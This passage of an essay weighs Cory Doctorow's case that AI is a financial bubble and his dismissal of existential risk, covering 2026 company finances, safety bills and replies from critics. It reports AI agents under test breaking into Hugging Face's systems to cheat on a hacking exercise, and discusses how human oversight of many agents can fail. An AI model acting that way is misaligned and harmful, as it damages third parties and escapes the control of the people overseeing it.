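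### Spending and revenue in late 2026

The commitments have since grown well past his figure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3tn of future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), though this includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Free cash flow, the money a company has left after running its business and paying for buildings and equipment, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Spending so far ahead of income looks like a bubble in one respect. But executives who use up all their spare cash on data centres are probably not just telling investors a story. They probably believe in the data centres, or fear what happens if a rival builds them first.

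Doctorow's claim about costs has fared worse. In September 2025 he wrote that each new customer made the AI companies lose more money, unlike the early web, which became cheaper to run as it grew. Anthropic's accounts contradict this. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes The Register's summary of the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3bn, up from $1.2bn a year earlier, while its operating loss fell from $2.1bn to $693m. It had been losing $1.75 for every dollar of revenue and was now losing about four cents. (The much-reported net loss of $80.7bn was mostly an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation.)

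Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue reached $17bn, but an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter became a loss of $567m in the third. Anthropic blamed expensive computing bought at short notice, and it also had $2bn of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, its profit margin was 15 per cent. That second exclusion matters here because shares are the money that Doctorow says companies type into a spreadsheet. If Anthropic's value collapsed, it would have to pay its staff more in cash. It has also committed to spending $895.4bn, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

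OpenAI is closer to the company Doctorow describes. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that its revenue rose by about half to $10bn in the third quarter, but its operating loss grew from $10.1bn to more than $10.9bn. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, notes that the *Financial Times* put the loss at $13.5bn. On either figure, OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up another $40bn in 2027.

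Doctorow was also right to distrust "annualised" revenue, which he describes as a company's best month multiplied by 12. Landymore writes that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50bn, $20bn less than it had told investors a month before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same figure for the end of November.

Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic's actual combined revenue for the quarter is $27bn, a rate of $108bn a year. In September 2025 Doctorow thought $45bn a year was an inflated figure for the whole industry. He also cited an estimate by the consultants Bain & Company that the industry would need $2tn a year by 2030 to justify its investments. The two companies' current rate is about 5 per cent of that.

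AI's customers have gained less than its sellers. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Doctorow's book cites a 2025 MIT study in which 95 per cent of commercial AI projects had no measurable effect on profit. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit in McKinsey's survey stayed flat, while Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. This may be because a few heavy users, many of them software companies, buy most of the AI, or because competition forces companies to pass their savings on to their customers. Doctorow would say that salesmen have persuaded many employers to buy something that does not work. Revenue could stay high for a while even if he is right, so the better test is whether customers renew their contracts after a few years of seeing the results.

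### Start-ups and Chinese developers

Fear of becoming a mature company cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic exist, because neither is a monopolist that has run out of room to grow. It may explain some of their funding, since Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. To explain the other investors, Doctorow borrows John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest in which each judge tries to guess whom the other judges will choose. An investor who thinks AI is useless can still profit by selling to a believer before the price falls. This explanation is plausible, but it applies to any bubble, whether or not monopolies are involved.

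Chinese developers fit his theory even less well. Alibaba is a dominant company looking for growth, but DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Both let anyone download their models for free, which is a poor way to build a monopoly. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), a congressional report named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using such models.

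Competition of this kind could burst the bubble more easily than anything in Doctorow's account of monopoly. Anthropic reported that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters. If good models become cheap everywhere, the companies that borrowed to build data centres could go bankrupt even if AI is extremely useful.

### What a crash would leave

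Doctorow expects most AI companies to fail and most data centres to close or be sold for parts, which would also shut down the largest models. People would lose retirement savings. In Salon he added that governments usually respond to a crash by cutting spending, which he thinks drives people towards fascism. He wants the bubble to burst soon because a bigger bubble will do more damage.

He expects the bubble to leave some useful things behind: programmers who are good at applied statistics, chips at a tenth of their price for climate scientists and film-effects artists, and free models that run on an ordinary laptop. He compares this to WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed in 2002 after a huge accounting fraud but left fibre-optic cable in the ground. He says AT&T now uses some of that cable to supply his home, which is doubtful, because WorldCom's network went to Verizon. He also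 says WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, died in prison, but Ebbers was released in December 2019 and died at home weeks later. His general point holds, since the telecoms boom did leave a lot of spare cable that others later used.

Chips left over from a bubble are less useful than leftover cable, which lasts for decades. Doctorow himself says that almost nothing except fresh fish loses value faster than chips. Cheap chips might help a climate scientist for a few years, but the buildings and power connections would last longer.

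He also calls AI "the asbestos in the walls of our technological society" and says people will spend a generation digging it out. The image suits bad AI-written code, which stays in a program after the company that produced it has gone. It suits the dismissed workers less well, because he fears that the AI that replaced them will vanish and leave nobody doing their jobs.

Pellon (2026), in *the conflation problem*, objects that a bubble is weak evidence about whether a technology works. Amazon's shares fell by 95 per cent in the dotcom crash, yet American online sales grew from $27.6bn in 2000 to $1.1tn in 2023. Doctorow accepts this about the web, but in his 2023 column he thought the largest AI models would cost too much to run, even for a buyer who got one for almost nothing. That was a reasonable doubt then, but Anthropic's customers now pay it $17bn a quarter. If it went bankrupt, a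 new owner would inherit that revenue without having to repay the old debts, which makes it much less likely that the models would be shut down.

### What would count against him

Doctorow said at the end of his Washington lecture that the AI bubble will burst, although he had opened by saying that nobody can predict the future. He relies on Stein's Law, an economist's saying that "anything that can't go on forever eventually stops." The law can't be used to predict when the bubble will burst, and he has been calling AI a bubble since December 2023.

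Doctorow's December 2023 column calling AI a bubble could be right even if it was early. Alan Greenspan, then head of America's central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. Share prices rose for three more years, but by October 2002 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was below its level on the day of the warning. By the same standard, a crash would confirm Doctorow's warning if it took AI companies' values below their December 2023 level, but not if it only erased the gains of 2026.

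The column's claim that AI's well-paid uses cannot tolerate mistakes has already proved wrong for writing code, which Doctorow (2024) listed among those uses. Programming has since become the AI industry's best business, partly because programmers can test what the AI produces.

Doctorow is unlikely to accept companies' own reports of success as evidence against the rest of his argument. In *Why businesses lie about AI* (2026), he cites the consultant Nikhil Suresh, who says that executives risk their jobs if they admit that AI has achieved nothing, and that he has never seen a large company's AI project succeed. Audited accounts are harder to dismiss. If OpenAI and Anthropic made operating profits for several years, counting pay in shares as a cost and buying their computing without help from their suppliers, Doctorow would be wrong that they "can't be profitable". If the data centres also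 earned back what they cost before their chips wore out, he would be wrong about the bubble.

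## Why he dismisses existential risk, and the replies

Doctorow thinks the threat of advanced AI to human survival is imaginary, though his arguments about jobs and the bubble don't depend on this. Near the end of his December 2025 lecture, he dismissed "AI Safety" as an effort to stop a machine from becoming sentient and "turning us all into paperclips". The phrase refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as it can uses up everything on Earth, including people, as raw material. Doctorow returned to the subject in April 2026 and several times that September, when some AI executives were calling for a slower pace. He argues that language models cannot become minds, that talk of doom is good advertising, that safety rules cost AI companies nothing, and that the case for worrying is a Pascal's wager.

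### Horses and locomotives

In the lecture, Doctorow updated the horse-breeding comparison from his 2020 column. He said that expecting bigger language models to become minds is like expecting ever faster mares to give birth to a locomotive. More text and chips make a model better at guessing the next word, but he thinks no amount of improvement will produce a human mind, because a human mind is a different kind of thing.

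The comparison is persuasive because everybody knows that horses cannot give birth to machines. It illustrates his belief that language models cannot lead to minds, but doesn't support it, because nobody knows whether that belief is true. Describing a program as "word-guessing" is also little guide to what it can do. To guess the next line of a proof correctly, a program has to work out somehow what follows from the lines before it. AI could also displace people without becoming like them, as locomotives put horses out of work without becoming horses.

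The case for existential risk requires AI systems that plan and act better than people do, that pursue something their makers did not want, and that people cannot correct in time. Each of these conditions may turn out to be false, but none requires the machine to be conscious. A virus can kill millions without an inner life. An admirer of Doctorow who reviewed his book made this objection, and thought he should have explained which step fails.

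AI's mathematical results in 2026 show how far capability can go without settling anything about consciousness. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1m each. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.)

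On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement accompanied by 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

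Doctorow had given his answer on mathematics on 3 November, between the two announcements. *Separable* (Doctorow, 2026) begins with the shows that Thomas Edison toured around America from 1915 to 1925. Edison put live musicians and a phonograph behind curtains, and audiences could not tell which they were hearing. Doctorow thinks this was because nobody had needed to tell a performance from a performer before. With practice, people learned to hear the phonograph's hiss. He thinks the same is happening with chatbots, which at first passed as human but whose prose many people now recognise.

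Doctorow writes, "No one is home inside the AI." He says people have had to get used to words without writers and paintings without painters, and now to mathematics without mathematicians. He leaves it to mathematicians to judge the results, but calls those results part of a series of flashy demonstrations that AI companies put on to keep investors' money coming in.

This is a good answer to anybody who thinks that a proof must have come from a mind. But it also means that a program without a mind can do some of the hardest intellectual work, and the argument that AI is dangerous needs only that. The phonograph is also a poor comparison because it could only play back what a musician had already performed. A theorem proved by an AI will still be true even if people learn to recognise the AI's proof as easily as a scratchy recording.

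Doctorow also notes that mathematicians regularly receive amateur "proofs" and seldom reply, since the experts he knows have never found a breakthrough in one. Computer checking makes the sender's reputation much less important. A mathematician still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement, but doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

The science writer Elise Cutts sees a similar separation in mathematics. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians have always been both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is taking over as the telescope. An astronomer who decides where to point the telescope is a centaur in Doctorow's sense. Understanding what the telescope finds may be harder, because the AI's draft of the Riemann proof in ordinary prose ran to 250,000 pages and Alpöge thought it unfit to publish.

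Proving theorems does not show that an AI will pursue goals its makers dislike. A more relevant case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking exercise broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, Doctorow (2026) replies that the chatbots had not set their own goals. Their training data included records that people publish after hacking contests, and he thinks the chatbots reproduced the contestants' tricks and boasting.

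The system may well have copied old tricks, but that did not make Hugging Face any safer. Doctorow himself describes the break-in as a way of cheating on the exercise. A system that does something harmful and unwanted to score well on a narrow task is a small example of what safety researchers worry about, whether it invented the method or copied it.

### Doom as advertising

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims and objects only to the consequences. As Doctorow puts it, the critics repeat what the boosters say and add "(and that's bad)". Someone who warns that AI is about to become superintelligent is endorsing the industry's claims about how powerful it is. An employer or investor may hear only the endorsement and conclude that AI must be worth a lot of money.

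He was making this argument by June 2023, after an American colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for getting in the way of its mission. News outlets repeated the story widely before Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was only a thought experiment. *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (Doctorow, 2023) argued that the story was compelling because it had a business model, and that it drew attention away from duller systems that can already reproduce discrimination in lending, hiring and parole.

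By September 2026 Doctorow gave AI executives more credit for sincerity. The computer scientist Cal Newport had argued on a podcast that they are terrified of what they are building, citing years of their words and actions. In *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (2026), Doctorow accepts that some of them believe in the danger, but thinks they share their boardrooms with cynics who spread the story because it sells software, and that each group believes it is using the other. This is more plausible than his earlier suggestion of a marketing ploy, but harder to disprove, since he can count a sincere executive as a believer and an insincere one as a cynic.

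Even if every executive were a cynic, the danger could still be real. When a speaker profits from a claim, it makes sense to trust them less and look for evidence from someone else. Many of the people who warn about AI do not work for AI companies. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on the deep-learning methods behind today's AI, has written an open letter asking workers at the leading AI companies to consider leaving. Losing their researchers would probably not help those companies raise money.

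Encouraging public fear is also risky for a company. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes a meeting in suburban New Jersey where residents asked their member of Congress about machines that improve themselves and take over the world. Barrett shares Doctorow's suspicion of AI executives, who in his view talk as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. But frightened voters can demand regulation, although Doctorow disputes that this would hurt the companies.

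Doctorow's complaint is most useful as a warning to journalists. The drone story was false, and reporters could have found that out by asking a few questions. The Hugging Face break-in did happen, and reporting it is not criti-hype, though reporters who compare it to a science fiction film make it sound like something it wasn't.

### What safety rules cost

In the lecture, Doctorow pointed out that no AI company's revenue forecast includes "Income from turning the human race into paperclips". A law against ending the world would therefore cost the industry nothing, and campaigning for one would not deflate the bubble. He wanted critics to attack the promise that AI will replace workers instead.

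Doctorow is right that a law prohibiting only the catastrophe would do AI companies no harm. But legislators have also proposed rules about what companies do long before that point, and these could cost them a great deal. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to others and would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is closer to the kind of law Doctorow describes because it sets no binding federal safety standards, but it too would let the government block dangerous models.

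A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would ban products that AI companies already sell. If so, investors who are paying for ever more capable models would lose what they had paid for.

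Doctorow changed his argument that same month. He had treated limits on superintelligence as costing AI companies nothing, but in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) he thinks limits would rescue them. Customers can easily switch chatbots, and makers of AI gadgets at a Las Vegas trade show told him they could change supplier with a click. Whenever one company finishes an expensive model, a rival releases a better one and takes its customers, so none of them can stop spending for long enough to earn the money back.

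The companies could agree to stop competing, but competition law forbids it. Chinese developers would also catch up, since Doctorow puts their free models only four months behind. He argues that if the government accepted that superintelligence threatened humanity, it would have to let the American companies coordinate a halt, and it would also ban the Chinese models. Doctorow (2026) made the same case in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, published in the Nerve, a British news site. Several of the largest technology companies have colluded before, secretly promising not to recruit each other's engineers.

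This argument is better than the one about paperclips, and it is reasonable to check any bill for the problem it describes. A costly approval process could keep small developers out of the market, and the House report on Chinese models already recommends barring those models from federal contracts, though on grounds of national security. But Doctorow goes too far in saying that the government "must" excuse the companies from competition law. Under an approval rule like Schiff's, each company would submit its own model, so the companies would not need a pact. They would still compete for customers, and each would lose sales while it waited for approval.

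Anthropic has since slowed its own work without such a pact. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If customers leave as quickly as Doctorow says, a company that does this alone risks losing them.

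The risk is small, however. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei also used the essay to set out a five-part plan for legislation (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*, 2026), and Doctorow expects AI bosses to want rules that bind every company. A long delay that let a competitor take the lead would be much stronger evidence against Doctorow's view.

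### Pascal's wager

In April 2026 Doctorow appeared with Bengio and the writer Astra Taylor before several hundred people in Montreal. Bengio runs LawZero, which aims to build AI as a "digital public good", open to inspection and designed to be safe. By Doctorow's account, Bengio expects AI to become far more powerful soon. Without a public-spirited version, he argued, AI would expose people to manipulation and surveillance, and the resulting chaos could endanger civilisation. He insisted several times that doing nothing about this possibility would be wildly irresponsible.

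Doctorow did not say so on stage, but he later wrote in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* that this had reminded him of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century French mathematician, argued that a rational person should try to believe in God. If p is the probability that God exists and heaven is infinitely good, the expected value of believing is p × ∞, which is infinite whenever p is above zero. The burden of going to church is finite, so believing is the better bet whether p is a half or one in a trillion.

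Doctorow objects to the AI version by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his figure, the industry has spent $1.4tn without producing a superintelligence. He says that Sam Altman wants another $2tn to $3tn and that Elon Musk wants to surround the sun with machinery to collect its energy. Doctorow asks why, if one sun is not enough, they would stop before two thousand.

The question is a good one for investors, but Bengio wanted protection against a superintelligence that other people might build, not investment in building one. Doctorow treats these opposite bets as the same. His objection can be adapted to Bengio's, since someone who warns of a disaster without giving a date can always say that it is still coming. Some warnings do have dates, however. Barrett mentions a former Anthropic employee who claimed that the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030, which can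 be checked in 2031.

The blogger Ozy Brennan makes a different reply in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, though the essay does not mention Doctorow. Brennan agrees that Pascal's reasoning is bad, because people cannot think sensibly about tiny probabilities and, once they try, have to consider countless other remote possibilities, such as a god who punishes believers. Brennan makes the same objection to anyone who claims a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping septillions of future people.

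When Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction was in the next decade, they gave figures like 10, 20 or 50 per cent. Brennan thinks those are too high, partly because people who spend their time together drift towards each other's opinions, and would guess about 1 per cent. That is still an ordinary probability, roughly the chance that a person has red hair. With about eight billion people alive, it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and the calculation doesn't depend on infinite rewards or future generations.

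Brennan concludes that governments should regulate a technology heavily if they are unsure whether it will kill everyone, and compares waiting for certainty to the delays over acid rain and climate change. This argument answers the charge that the reasoning is Pascalian, but it does not establish the 1 per cent figure, which Brennan reluctantly offers as a guess. Doctorow would put the figure far lower because he thinks language models cannot lead to intelligence, so most of his case against Bengio rests on the analogy of the horse and the locomotive.

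One of Brennan's readers, who works in AI safety, suggested that the wager might instead lie in trying to reduce the risk, because a typical person's effect on it may be tiny even if the risk is large. That is a fair worry for somebody choosing a career, but it matters less to a government, which can stop a company from releasing a model.

### Corporations as artificial life forms

Doctorow ends his post about Montreal by saying that he, like Bengio, is terrified of artificial life forms that people can no longer control, by which he means limited liability corporations. He argues that they corrupt public knowledge, have captured legislatures and courts, and already endanger humanity. Governments can also use the technology these companies sell as a weapon. For example, Donald Trump could order John Deere to switch off another country's tractors, or cut Denmark off from American software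 to get Greenland.

This comparison undermines what he says about horses. A corporation is dangerous because it is powerful, pursues profit at other people's expense and resists correction. It is not conscious, and Doctorow's complaint does not depend on consciousness. He could answer that a corporation gets its abilities from the people in it, while an AI has no people in it. But companies are now giving some of those people's work to AI agents, so that difference is shrinking.

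Doctorow offers Bengio a deal in which they would first work together on the open, auditable platforms and device software that Doctorow wants now. This public technology would free other countries from dependence on American companies, and he thinks it might also leave the people trying to build a superintelligence without the means to do it. If the danger remained, he would help Bengio recruit the same programmers to work against it.

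The offer seems sincere, and both men want technology that the public can inspect. But Bengio would have to postpone most of his own project, because an open phone or tractor would do little to make a dangerous AI model safe. He thinks powerful AI is coming soon, and replacing the world's commercial software could take decades.

Doctorow's work on labour connects more closely to "gradual disempowerment", a worry among some AI-safety researchers that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover by a machine. In this scenario, companies, armies and governments hand over one task after another to AI because it is cheaper or faster. Institutions treat people well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, so people would have less and less power to object. The admiring reviewer of Doctorow's book argues that reverse centaurs are an early stage of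 gradual disempowerment.

The radiologist in the Kaiser pitch, who signs diagnoses she cannot properly check, fits that description. If judges, loan officers and civil servants worked the same way, people would still approve every decision but control few of them. Doctorow thinks that bosses would control such a system and that workers could take power back by organising. In the disempowerment scenario, the bosses lose control too, because a company that kept people in charge would fall behind competitors that did not.

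Doctorow's account of automation blindness should also trouble anyone who hopes to keep advanced AI safe by having people approve its actions. If a radiologist cannot stay alert for a rare missed tumour, an engineer supervising thousands of AI agents may also fail to notice the one breaking the rules.
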